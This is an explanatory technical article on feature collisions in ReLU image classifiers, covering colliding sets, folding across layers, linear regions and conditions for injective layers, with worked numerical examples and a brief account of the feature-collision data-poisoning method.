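# Feature collisions in ReLU networks: how very different inputs can share activations and a classification

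## What is a feature collision?

A feature collision occurs when a neural network computes the same internal values for two different inputs. An image classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers, turns that list into another, and produces a label after several such steps. If two pictures give the same list at any step, everything after that step is the same for both, including the label, even if the pictures look nothing alike to a person.

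This sense of the term comes from *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, a 2019 NeurIPS paper by Li, Zhang and Malik. They borrowed the word "collision" from hashing, a technique that maps data of any size to short codes. Two different items collide when they have the same code. The paper claimed that colliding inputs are abundant in common networks and that ReLU, a standard component, is enough to produce them.

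### From pixels to a predicted class

A classifier is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. MIT's *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks* gives the form F₃(F₂(F₁(x))) for three layers. The running example is MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the input x is a list of 784 numbers.

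A typical layer has d inputs and N units, and it learns an N × d matrix of weights W and a list of N biases b during training. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + b, which gives one number per unit, called the unit's pre-activation. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results, y = max(Wx + b, 0), are the activations, which together make up the layer's features. A unit is active for a given input if its pre-activation is positive, and N+ is the number of active units. The small MNIST network in Li and colleagues' paper has two such layers of 256 units between its 784 input pixels and its output, so the first layer has 256 × 784 = 200,704 weights.

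The last layer usually has no ReLU. It produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. For display, softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a lecture example from Farhadi and Pratt (2026), logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

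### Exact and approximate collisions

Write Fₖ(x) for the activations at layer k when the network's input is x. An exact collision at layer k is a pair of different inputs x and x′ with Fₖ(x) = Fₖ(x′), which is the definition that Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Exact feature collisions in neural networks*, adopt. If no such pair exists, the map from inputs to layer k is injective. A collision carries forward because the next layer, fₖ₊₁, has nothing else to work from:

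Fₖ₊₁(x) = fₖ₊₁(Fₖ(x)) = fₖ₊₁(Fₖ(x′)) = Fₖ₊₁(x′).

The same line applies to the layer after that, and so on to the logits and the predicted class.

The argument holds only if the layers are deterministic and layer k is the only route forward. Layers are normally deterministic once training is over, though some methods switch units off at random during training. Many modern networks have shortcuts that carry earlier values around a layer. In those networks, the two inputs must produce the same values in any shortcut around layer k as well as in layer k itself.

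An approximate collision is a pair of clearly different inputs whose activations at a layer differ by less than a stated tolerance. Later layers can enlarge this small difference, so the network may still classify the two inputs differently. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so each layer can stretch the gap by at most the largest factor by which its weight matrix W stretches any vector. The gap at the logits is therefore at most the original gap times the product of these factors. The predicted class stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the highest logit's lead over the second-highest. In a deep network, this bound may be too loose to guarantee that, so the practical test is to run the colliding inputs through the network and compare the predictions, as Li and colleagues did.

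Ozbulak and colleagues construct collisions that are mathematically exact, but rounding in computer arithmetic can make them slightly inexact. When they ran the construction on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, rounding left values of up to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ where the algebra gives zero, a difference too small to affect their results.

### Same features, same logits, same class

Two images that share features also share logits and a label, but the converse is false. Two images can have the same label but different logits, or the same logits but different features. All three cases occur in a network small enough to check by hand, which takes two pixel values, p and q. Its hidden layer has two units, with activations h₁ = max(p, 0) and h₂ = max(q − 3, 0). Its logits are h₁ + h₂ for class 1 and 3 − h₁ − h₂ for class 2.

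| Input (p, q) | Pre-activations | Activations | Logits | Class | Shared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 2, −2 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 1 | |
| B = (2, 2) | 2, −1 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 1 | activations, logits, class |
| C = (1, 4) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | logits, class |
| D = (4, 1) | 4, −2 | 4, 0 | 4, −1 | 1 | class only |

A and B collide at the hidden layer because ReLU maps both −2 and −1 to zero. C has different hidden activations but the same logits as A and B, because the output layer adds the two activations and 1 + 1 equals 2 + 0. D shares only their classification.

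*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines three sets of inputs for a given input x: those with the same activations as x at a chosen layer, those with the same logits, and those with the same predicted class. Each set lies inside the next, so inputs that share activations also share logits and a predicted class, but inputs that share a class need not share activations.

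This distinction matters when reading the literature, because there are striking examples at every level. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, altered a photograph of a goose step by step until it looked like a Scottish terrier, while a ResNet-50 continued to predict "goose" with very high confidence. This result concerns only one class and its confidence; the hidden activations may have changed a good deal. Jacobsen and colleagues produced images with quite different content for which a classifier gives exactly the same logits over all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But their network was invertible up to its final step, so no two images share a full set of activations at any hidden layer. The images match only at the end, where the classifier takes 1,000 of its final numbers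 as logits and leaves the rest unused. Li and colleagues say this work is about collisions of predictions, and contrast it with their own collisions of lower-level features. "Logits" would be more exact than "predictions", but the contrast holds for this experiment.

### Why some collisions are unavoidable

Any ReLU network that maps 784 pixels to 10 logits must give some different images identical logits. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains that such networks are continuous and piecewise affine, meaning that the input space divides into convex regions and the network computes a single map Ax + c within each one. For MNIST, A has 10 rows and 784 columns, so its null space (the directions in which x can move without changing Ax) has at least 774 dimensions. From an image in the interior of a region, a small enough step in any of those directions leaves all ten logits unchanged.

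The conclusion holds for continuous networks in general, not only those with ReLU. Ozbulak and colleagues derive it from invariance of domain, a theorem L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912. By that theorem, a continuous injective map from 784-dimensional space to itself must send open sets (sets with some room around every point) to open sets. If the logits were an injective function of the image, appending 774 zeros to the ten logits would give a continuous injective map into 784 dimensions. But its values would all lie in a flat ten-dimensional slice, which contains no open set, and this would contradict the theorem.

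These forced collisions can involve large changes to the input. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, as stated in notes from the University of Toronto, every continuous map from the n-sphere to n-dimensional space takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. We can apply this to MNIST by dividing the image into 11 blocks of 71 pixels (three pixels are left over), starting from uniform mid-grey, and brightening or darkening each block by its own amount. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the squares of the 11 amounts add up to 0.25, these images form a 10-sphere, and the opposite of each image is its photographic negative. So for any continuous ten-class network, some block pattern and its negative receive identical logits. The two are √71 ≈ 8.4 apart in Euclidean distance. Li and colleagues report an average distance of 10.21 between MNIST images, apparently on the same scale. Neither pattern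 looks like a digit, so the example shows only that colliding inputs can be far apart.

A counting argument also applies to real image files, whose pixel values are whole numbers. At 8 bits per pixel, there are 2⁶²⁷² possible MNIST-sized images, but ten 32-bit logits can take at most 2³²⁰ values, so many images must share the same logits. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) applies this pigeonhole principle to networks with binary inputs and fewer binary outputs. The paper also distinguishes the existence of a collision from the ability to find one. For random weights and a specially designed oscillating activation function, it proves that any algorithm that commits to the input one coordinate at a time has an exponentially small chance of producing two colliding inputs that differ in a sizeable share of their coordinates. It leaves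 the question open for other kinds of algorithm. Theory and experiments in this field show that ReLU on continuous inputs offers no such protection.

The first hidden layer of Li and colleagues' MNIST network has 784 inputs and 256 units, so the null space of its weight matrix has at least 528 dimensions. The layer therefore has exact collisions even before ReLU is applied. This argument doesn't apply to a layer with more units than inputs, though such a layer may still have collisions for other reasons. A network with a large final output can also have collisions if one of its earlier layers is narrower than the input. Ozbulak and colleagues give the example of autoencoders, which map an image to another image of the same size but usually pass it through a narrower layer first.

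### Which differences a classifier discards

A collision is not in itself a defect. A digit classifier that gave the same logits to a 7 and to the same 7 shifted by one pixel would be working well. Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones using an oracle, in practice a human judge. A change to the input is a nuisance change if the oracle's label stays the same, as with a small shift or a partly covered object, and a semantic change if the label changes. A classifier has good reason to discard nuisance changes, but discarding semantic ones is harmful. We can't tell from the dimension argument which kind of change those 774 directions contain, because the argument depends only on the number of pixels and logits and would also hold for a perfect classifier.

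Ordinary adversarial examples are the opposite kind of failure, in which a change too small for a person to notice alters the predicted class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) compare the two kinds in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the input moves by at most a small distance ε and the prediction changes. In an invariance-based one, the true label changes but the prediction does not. Li and colleagues present collisions as large changes without a response, but a change can be large in distance or in meaning, and these measures can disagree. One of Tramèr and colleagues' examples turns a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. Fine-grained noise, conversely, can be large in Euclidean distance and still hard to see.

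The same image can be both a feature collision and an adversarial example, depending on which image it is compared with. The terrier image that a ResNet-50 labels "goose" differs greatly from the goose photograph, but the network does not respond to the difference. The image is also nearly indistinguishable from a real terrier photograph. If the network labels that photograph correctly, the altered image is an ordinary adversarial example relative to it. Jacobsen and colleagues state more generally that the key difference between the two failures is the choice of reference image.

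Two inputs can share a predicted class because the network misclassifies one of them. An 8 misclassified as a 3, for example, shares its predicted class with every correctly classified 3. Tramèr and colleagues restrict their invariance-based examples to small distances because otherwise any such mistake would qualify. Matching hidden features are much stronger evidence than a shared class that the network has discarded the difference between two inputs, since no later layer can recover it.

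### The other meaning, in data poisoning

The phrase "feature collision" was already in print, with an extra condition, when Li and colleagues took it up. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used it for a way to craft poisoned training data, that is, examples which an attacker slips into a training set to control what the finished model does. They choose a target image t and a base image b from another class, and look for the image x that minimises

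‖F(x) − F(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where F gives the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. The first term draws x towards a collision with the target. The second keeps x close to the base image in pixels, so that a person still sees the base class and labels it accordingly, and β sets the balance between the two.

Li and colleagues note the difference in a footnote. Their colliding inputs must be close to the target in features but may lie anywhere in pixel space. Setting β to zero in the formula removes the extra condition and leaves a search for an approximate collision as they define it. A successful poison image is therefore a collision under both definitions, but most inputs that meet Li and colleagues' definition would be useless as poison because they need not resemble any particular image. Shafahi and colleagues also offer a sensible way to choose a tolerance. In one experiment,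 they stopped the search once the two sets of features were less than 3 units apart, where 3 was the smallest distance between any two of their training images.

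## Why can a ReLU layer give different inputs the same activations?

ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero, so an inactive unit outputs zero whether its pre-activation is −0.1 or −100. An input can therefore change without affecting the layer's activations, as long as the active units keep their exact values and the inactive units stay inactive. How much the input can change depends mainly on how many units are active.

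### The conditions for a collision

Let t be a target input to the layer and x any other input. Write wᵢ for row i of W and bᵢ for the matching bias, so that unit i has the pre-activation wᵢ·x + bᵢ. For x to give the same activations as t, every unit must meet one condition:

- If unit i is active at t, then wᵢ·x + bᵢ = wᵢ·t + bᵢ, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged.
- If unit i is inactive at t, then wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ 0, because every such value becomes zero.

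Li and colleagues note that these conditions are necessary and sufficient. The inputs that meet all of them, including t itself, make up the colliding set of t.

A layer with two inputs, three units, zero biases and weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) has pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. At the target (2, −1) these are 2, −1 and −1, so the activations are (2, 0, 0). Another input gives the same activations if x₁ = 2, which matches the active unit, and if x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, which keep the other two units at zero. With x₁ = 2, the last condition becomes x₂ ≥ −2. The colliding set is therefore the vertical segment from (2, 0) to (2, −2).

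The target (2, 1) has pre-activations 2, 1 and −3. Its two active units fix x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so no other input collides with it. This remains true if we remove the third unit from the layer, but the colliding set of (2, −1) grows. Its conditions are now x₁ = 2 and x₂ ≤ 0, so the segment becomes a ray that starts at (2, 0) and points downwards.

Descriptions of such sets predate Li and colleagues' paper. *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* (Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues, 2017) studies the preimage of a given output, which is the set of all inputs that produce it. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) gives the same equations and inequalities as above.

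### Proposition 1 and its proof

Li and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 1. Let W₊ contain the N+ rows of W whose units are active at t, and let W₋ contain the other rows. If N+ is less than d, the colliding set is a convex polyhedron, possibly unbounded, inside an affine subspace of at least d − N+ dimensions. (An affine subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin.) If the null space of W₊ also lies inside the null space of W₋, the colliding set is that entire subspace.

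The proof starts with the equations, which amount to W₊(x − t) = 0. Their solutions are the points t + v, where v is any vector in the null space of W₊. This matrix has N+ rows, so its rank is at most N+ and its null space has at least d − N+ dimensions. The solutions therefore form an affine subspace of at least that dimension.

Next come the inequalities. At t + v, an inactive unit has the pre-activation wᵢ·t + bᵢ + wᵢ·v. If wᵢ·v is zero for every v in the null space of W₊, this value never changes. It was zero or less at t, so the unit imposes no restriction. Otherwise the inequality divides the affine subspace along a flat boundary and keeps one side, which is a half-space. The colliding set is the intersection of these half-spaces, and an intersection of finitely many half-spaces is by definition a convex polyhedron. If no inactive unit imposes a restriction, the whole affine subspace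 remains. This is the case where the null space of W₊ lies inside that of W₋. ∎

In the worked example, the target (2, −1) has one active unit, with the row (1, 0). The null space of W₊ is the vertical direction, and the affine subspace is the line x₁ = 2, which has dimension d − N₊ = 2 − 1 = 1. The second unit restricts the line to x₂ ≤ 0, and the third restricts it to x₂ ≥ −2.

The set of inputs that share activations at a layer is convex, meaning that any blend of two inputs in the set is also in the set. Along the straight line between the two inputs, each pre-activation changes at a constant rate. If it has the same value at both ends, it keeps that value in between. If it is zero or less at both ends, it stays zero or less, so the ReLU still outputs zero. At the first layer, where the inputs are pixels, the average of two colliding images is a third image that collides with both.

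### When the set is smaller or larger than the count suggests

The surrounding subspace has dimension at least d − N+, but the colliding set itself can be smaller. In the worked example, all three pre-activations are zero at the input (0, 0), so N+ = 0 and the surrounding subspace is the entire plane. But the colliding set contains only (0, 0), because no other input satisfies x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.

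| Target | Pre-activations | Activations | N+ | Colliding set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | (2, 1) alone |
| (2, −1) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 1 | segment from (2, 0) to (2, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | −1, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 1 | segment from (−2, 0) to (0, −2) |
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) alone |

The colliding set can shrink in this way only when some inactive unit has a pre-activation of exactly zero. If all the inactive units are strictly below zero at t, a short enough step in any direction in the null space of W₊ keeps them there. The colliding set then has the same dimension as that null space and, when N+ is less than d, infinitely many members. This is the case for most targets, because the inputs that give a unit with nonzero weights a pre-activation of exactly zero form a hyperplane (a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space), which has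 no volume. Changing the third bias in the example from 0 to −1 also prevents the shrinkage, since every point of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) then gives the activations (0, 0, 0).

The proposition doesn't cover targets with d or more active units. Like (2, 1), these targets usually collide with no other input, but they can if some active rows are multiples of others. In a layer with the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), both units are active at (2, 1), yet every point on the line x₁ = 2 gives the same activations. The condition N+ < d is therefore sufficient for collisions at an ordinary target, but not necessary. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, a 2026 analysis of layers with random weights, starts from the same count of active rows to study when a layer has no collisions at all.

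The colliding set is easiest to describe completely when the layer is square, with N = d and an invertible W. Each inactive unit then has a direction that lowers its pre-activation and leaves every other unit's unchanged. Carlsson builds the colliding set from these directions. The set has one corner, W⁻¹(y − b), where every inactive unit has a pre-activation of exactly zero, and it contains every point we can reach from there by moving any non-negative amount along each direction. Without its third row, the worked example is a layer of this kind, with its corner at (2, 0) and one direction, (0, −1). A square layer's colliding set is a single point if every unit is active, and unbounded otherwise. It gains one dimension for each zero in the output, as *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) also finds.

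Carlsson describes computing these sets for fully connected layers as intractable, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with d. That is fair for listing every corner of a polyhedron, since even a cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. But we can test whether a particular input belongs to the set by multiplying it by W, adding b and checking N conditions.

### Null space, flat half and folding

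Two inputs can have the same activations in three ways. Their difference may lie in the null space of the weight matrix W, so W maps both to the same pre-activations. Their pre-activations may differ only where both are negative, and ReLU sets those values to zero. Several layers together may also fold the input space, mapping separate regions to the same activations.

The null space of W causes collisions even without ReLU, because moving an input along it leaves every pre-activation unchanged. In the first layer of the MNIST network, it accounts for at least 528 dimensions of every colliding set. How far a trained model exceeds this minimum depends on its weights.

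ReLU can also cause collisions because it maps every negative pre-activation to zero. In the worked example, W has rank 2, so only v = 0 satisfies Wv = 0, and any two different inputs have different pre-activations. The inputs (2, −1) and (2, −2) still collide because the second unit's pre-activation moves from −1 to −2 and the third's from −1 to 0, and ReLU turns all four numbers into zero. In the MNIST network's first layer, each inactive unit removes one equation and can add a dimension to the 528. If half of the 256 units were inactive, the colliding set would typically have 784 − 128 = 656 dimensions.

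We can tell these two sources apart in any single-layer collision by comparing the two inputs' pre-activations. If they are all equal, the inputs differ by a vector in the null space of W. If some differ, those units must be inactive for both inputs, and the collision depends on ReLU. Li and colleagues attribute their polyhedra to the activation function and the architecture, and argue that training on other data can't in general change whether they exist. This is right for a layer with fewer units than input dimensions, though the null space would cause collisions there even without ReLU. In a layer with at least as many units as input dimensions, whether N+ falls below d depends on the weights and the target.

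Inputs in a flat region can differ greatly. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) shows an image of a 3 and two altered versions, labeled 6 and 4 in the captions, that all have identical features. The paper describes ReLU as an efficient way for a network to acquire invariances and notes that most other common activation functions are injective.

Folding needs more than one layer. A later layer gives the same activations to inputs that an earlier layer kept apart. Take a single number x and a first layer with two units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). This layer is injective, because h₁ − h₂ gives back x. The next layer computes h₁ + h₂, which is the absolute value of x:

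- For x = 3, the first layer gives (3, 0) and the sum is 3.
- For x = −3, the first layer gives (0, 3) and the sum is 3.

The network folds the number line at zero, laying one half on top of the other. It merges 3 and −3 through a null space, since their activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) differ by (3, −3), which the weights (1, 1) map to zero. Folding differs from a collision in a single layer, where every input between two colliding inputs collides with them too. Here 3 and −3 collide with each other but not with any input between them.

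### Where the idea of folding comes from

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues gave the original account in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). They say a map "identifies" two regions of its input space if it sends both to the same set of outputs, and picture this as folding the space until the regions coincide. Their first example takes the absolute value of each of two coordinates, which folds the plane twice and puts all four quadrants on top of one another. The underlying observation appeared about two months earlier in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), which describes a ReLU layer as mapping several input regions to an equivalent set of activations.

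Montúfar and colleagues also show how to make more than one fold with a few units. For three units, their formula is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(2x − 2).

As x increases from 0, the result rises to 1/2 at x = 1/2, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and then rises again. The inputs 1/4, 3/4 and 5/4 all give 1/4. (The paper describes strips one unit wide, but the formula as printed makes them half a unit wide.) If a second stage multiplies the result by three and applies the same function again, each value between 0 and 1/2 comes from three values at the first stage, and each of those comes from three inputs, so nine inputs now give the same result. With L stages there are 3ᴸ, so the number of inputs a network can merge grows exponentially with its depth.

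Montúfar and colleagues saw this as an advantage. Anything that later layers compute on the folded space applies to every region that the folds have merged, so a deep network can represent a complicated function with few weights. They wanted to explain why depth helps, and they chose weights specifically to produce their exponential counts. Their evidence from a trained network is more limited. They picked one hidden unit, found two inputs that gave it similar activations, and altered one input until the activations were equal. This shows that two inputs can share the activation of one unit, but a feature collision requires them to share the activations of every unit in the layer.

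### Linear regions and activation patterns

An activation pattern records which units are active for an input, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. All inputs with the same pattern form a linear region, on which the network computes a single affine map. This follows because, with the pattern fixed, ReLU either copies a unit's pre-activation or replaces it with zero. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* writes this as multiplication by a mask. If D is the diagonal matrix with the pattern on its diagonal, one hidden layer followed by an output layer computes

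W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and this is affine in x for as long as D stays the same.

In the worked example, each unit switches on or off along a line through the origin, and the three lines divide the plane into six regions. (With suitable biases there would be seven, the maximum for three lines.) In the region containing (2, −1), the pattern is 100 and the layer computes (x₁, 0, 0), so all points on a vertical segment within the region have the same activations. In the region containing (2, 1), the pattern is 110 and the layer computes (x₁, x₂, 0), so different points within the region have different activations. The six regions alternate between one and two active units, and those with one active unit fill half the plane.

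The network applies the same formula to two inputs that share a pattern, but the results can differ. The inputs (2, −1) and (4, −1) both have the pattern 100, but their activations are (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0). Inputs that have the same activations at a layer also share a pattern at that layer, because equal activations are positive in the same places. Their patterns at earlier layers can still differ. In the folding example, 3 and −3 collide at the second layer, although their first-layer patterns are 10 and 01.

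Linear regions are convex in deep networks too. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) explains why this holds for networks without biases. Once we fix the states of all earlier units, each pre-activation is a linear function of the network's input, so finitely many linear inequalities define the region. The same argument works with biases, which make the function affine. But the boundary at which a single deep unit switches on need not be flat across the whole input space. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) explains that this boundary can bend wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier unit, because the affine map that feeds the deep unit changes there.

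A region can have as many faces as the network has units, but usually only a few of the inequalities that define it form faces. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) counted faces and found that the regions were relatively simple both at random initialisation and during training. They informally call a region simple if it has fewer faces than half the number of units.

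### Measuring folding in trained networks

For a decade after Montúfar and colleagues' paper, accounts of folding remained qualitative. The first measure came from Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, and it relies on activation patterns. They walk in a straight line from one input to another and record the pattern at each step. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of units whose states differ. Their folding measure is

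χ = 1 − (greatest Hamming distance from the starting pattern) / (total Hamming distance travelled).

If every unit switches at most once along the path, the two distances are equal and χ is 0. If some units switch and later switch back, the total distance along the path is greater than the distance gained, so χ is positive. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches at a hyperplane, which a straight line can cross only once, so χ is always 0. Folding in this sense therefore requires at least two hidden layers.

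Suppose we add a bias of −1 to the absolute-value network, so that its second-layer unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). As the input moves from −3 to 3, this unit switches off at −1 and on again at 1, while each first-layer unit switches once. The total distance is 4 and the greatest distance from the start is 3, so χ = 1/4.

Lewandowski and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with 60 hidden units arranged in six ways, from two layers of 30 to ten layers of 6. Among the networks that reached high accuracy, a summary measure of folding along paths between pairs of digits had a correlation of 0.987 with depth, for the random seed that gave the best performance. This is weak evidence for a general law, because it comes from at most six architectures and one favourable seed. The networks that trained poorly showed much less folding. The team also trained networks with ten times as many units per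 layer. The share of paths with any folding rose from 0.35 to 0.97 for two layers and from 0.44 to 0.99 for three, while the size of χ hardly changed. We should expect some increase in the share, because a path counts if even one unit switches twice, and a larger network has more units that might.

These results show that straight paths through trained networks often revisit earlier unit states, but they don't measure how many inputs collide. In the absolute-value network without the extra bias, 3 and −3 collide exactly, but χ = 0 on a path from −3 to 3 (unless a sampled point falls exactly on zero) because the second-layer unit is active on both sides. If we give the version with the extra bias two more second-layer units that copy h₁ and h₂, no inputs collide, but χ stays above zero because the original second-layer unit still switches off and on again.

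In a follow-up, *The Space Between*, Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025) call two inputs equivalent when their activation patterns match, which again is a weaker relation than a collision. They also outline a training method that would penalise low folding, because they hypothesise that folding helps a network generalise by capturing symmetries in the data. Montúfar and colleagues take the same view of merging, whereas Li and colleagues are concerned about inputs that a network can't tell apart.

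### From a layer's input space back to pixels

Proposition 1 describes a colliding set in the space of inputs to one layer. For the first layer, those inputs are pixels, and the only further restriction is that their values must stay within a permitted range, say 0 to 1. With this restriction, the set is always bounded and still convex. For a deeper layer, the inputs are the previous layer's activations, which adds two complications.

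Many points in the colliding set don't correspond to any image. ReLU never produces negative numbers, so Carlsson also requires every input to the layer to be zero or more. If the three-unit layer of the worked example followed another ReLU layer, only (2, 0) would remain of the segment from (2, 0) to (2, −2), and the target (2, −1) could never occur. The layer would have no collisions on the inputs that reach it, because its first two units would copy x₁ and x₂. A study of several layers together must therefore also examine which values the previous layer can produce, as *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* points out.

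Non-negative values can be unreachable too. In the absolute-value network, the second layer computes h₁ + h₂, so its colliding set for the target (3, 0) is the line h₁ + h₂ = 3. The non-negative part of this line is the segment from (3, 0) to (0, 3). No input produces its midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), because x would have to be both 1.5 and −1.5. The first layer can never produce two positive values at once, so of the segment's infinitely many points, only the two ends are reachable, from the inputs 3 and −3. Li and colleagues' remark that any point in the polyhedron corresponds to a colliding example therefore holds for a first layer with unrestricted inputs, but doesn't hold in general for deeper layers.

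The other complication is shape. The set {3, −3} isn't convex, since its midpoint, 0, gives an output of 0. A two-dimensional version is easier to picture. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) builds one from the triangular function

T(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − 2ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1),

which rises from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 0 and falls back to 0 at z = 1. The example is meant to have two separate peaks, at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). As printed it subtracts 2 inside each of its outer ReLUs, which would make the function zero everywhere, but subtracting 1 gives the intended result:

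f(p, q) = ReLU(T(p + 2) + T(q + 2) − 1) + ReLU(T(p − 2) + T(q − 2) − 1).

The inputs with f = 1/2 form the outlines of two separate diamonds, one around each peak. Neither outline is convex. A blend of two colliding inputs can easily land inside a diamond or between the two diamonds, where f is not 1/2.

The colliding set is still convex within any one linear region of the earlier layers, because the map from pixels to the deeper layer's inputs is affine there, and the pixels that an affine map sends into a convex set form a convex set. Over the whole image space, the colliding set is a union of these convex pieces, at most one for each linear region. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, recall the general version of this result and use it to compute the pieces. Their algorithm starts from a set of outputs and works backwards through the layers, undoing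 each activation function one linear piece at a time and then the affine map. In their two-dimensional example, one intermediate piece disappears at the next ReLU step because it lies outside the values that ReLU can produce.

Reachability also affects how many new collisions a deeper layer adds. The second hidden layer of the MNIST network has 256 inputs and 256 units. Suppose that 128 units are active in each hidden layer for some image. Proposition 1 gives the second layer a colliding set inside a subspace of at least 256 − 128 = 128 dimensions. But under small changes to the image, the first layer's inactive units stay at zero, so only 128 of the second layer's inputs can vary. The second layer's 128 active units impose 128 equations on those inputs, which have only one solution unless the weights are specially related. Nearby images then collide at the second layer only if they already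 collide at the first. The second layer is certain to add new collisions nearby only if its active units are fewer than the first-layer activations that can vary independently.

Deep collisions can still be common, but this limits what Proposition 1 can guarantee about them. In their ImageNet experiments, Li and colleagues looked for collisions at a deep layer of the classifier VGG-16, then blended the resulting images pixel by pixel. Proposition 1 would guarantee the result if they had blended the inputs to that layer. Because they blended pixels instead, they had to check the result by running the network on the blends.

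## When does a ReLU layer keep every pair of inputs apart?

A ReLU layer is injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same activations, when every input leaves enough units active to determine it. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into an exact condition on the weights in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*. If the inputs are unrestricted, an injective layer needs at least twice as many units as input dimensions, or roughly seven times as many if the weights are random.

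### The spanning criterion

If the biases are zero, the layer is injective exactly when, for every input x, the rows wᵢ of the weight matrix with wᵢ·x ≥ 0 span the input space, meaning that every d-dimensional vector is a linear combination of those rows.

If the criterion fails at some x, there is a nonzero vector v perpendicular to every row with a response of zero or more. All the other responses are strictly negative, so a short enough step along v leaves the activations unchanged, as in the previous section.

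*The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* gives a short proof of the converse. Suppose the criterion holds and two inputs a and b have the same activations. Take any row wᵢ whose response at their midpoint is zero or more. If its unit outputs the same positive number for a and b, its responses to them are equal. If its unit outputs zero for both, neither response is positive, but their average is the response at the midpoint, which isn't negative, so both are zero. Either way, wᵢ·(a − b) = 0. By the criterion, these rows span the space, so a = b.

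The layer with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) keeps every pair of inputs apart. Inside each quadrant, one horizontal and one vertical row give positive activations, and together these rows span the plane. The inputs (2, −1) and (2, −2), which collided in the three-unit layer of the previous section, now give (2, 0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 2). For any input, the first activation minus the third equals x₁, and the second minus the fourth equals x₂.

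The phrase "zero or more" matters on the boundaries between quadrants. At (1, 0), only one unit is active, so N+ is less than d, but the input doesn't collide with any other. The rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) both have a response of exactly zero, so a vertical step in either direction switches one of them on.

Four rows aren't always enough in the plane. If we replace (0, −1) with (−1, −1), only the row (1, 0) has a nonnegative dot product with (2, −1), and one row can't span the plane.

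### What the bias changes

The same proof works with a bias if we replace the response wᵢ·x with the pre-activation wᵢ·x + bᵢ. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) states the criterion in this form. For example, a layer with a single input x could have two units, max(x + b₁, 0) and max(−x + b₂, 0). The first unit is active above −b₁ and the second below b₂, so they leave no gap as long as b₁ + b₂ ≥ 0. If both biases are −1, every input between −1 and 1 gives (0, 0).

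A bias can introduce collisions into an injective layer, but if inputs are unrestricted, it can't make a layer with collisions injective. Suppose that for some input x, the weight rows whose dot product with x is zero or positive don't span the input space. If we multiply x by a large enough number, every negative dot product outweighs its bias, so those units stay off. The remaining rows still don't span the space, so the layer still has collisions.

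Puthawala and colleagues also offer a simpler rule: discard every row with a negative bias and test the rest as if their biases were zero. Any layer that passes is injective, but some injective layers fail. For example, if the four-row layer has biases 1, 1, −½ and −½, only the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain, and they fail the test. The layer still has no collisions, because the biases of each opposite pair of rows add up to ½.

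### At least twice as many units as inputs

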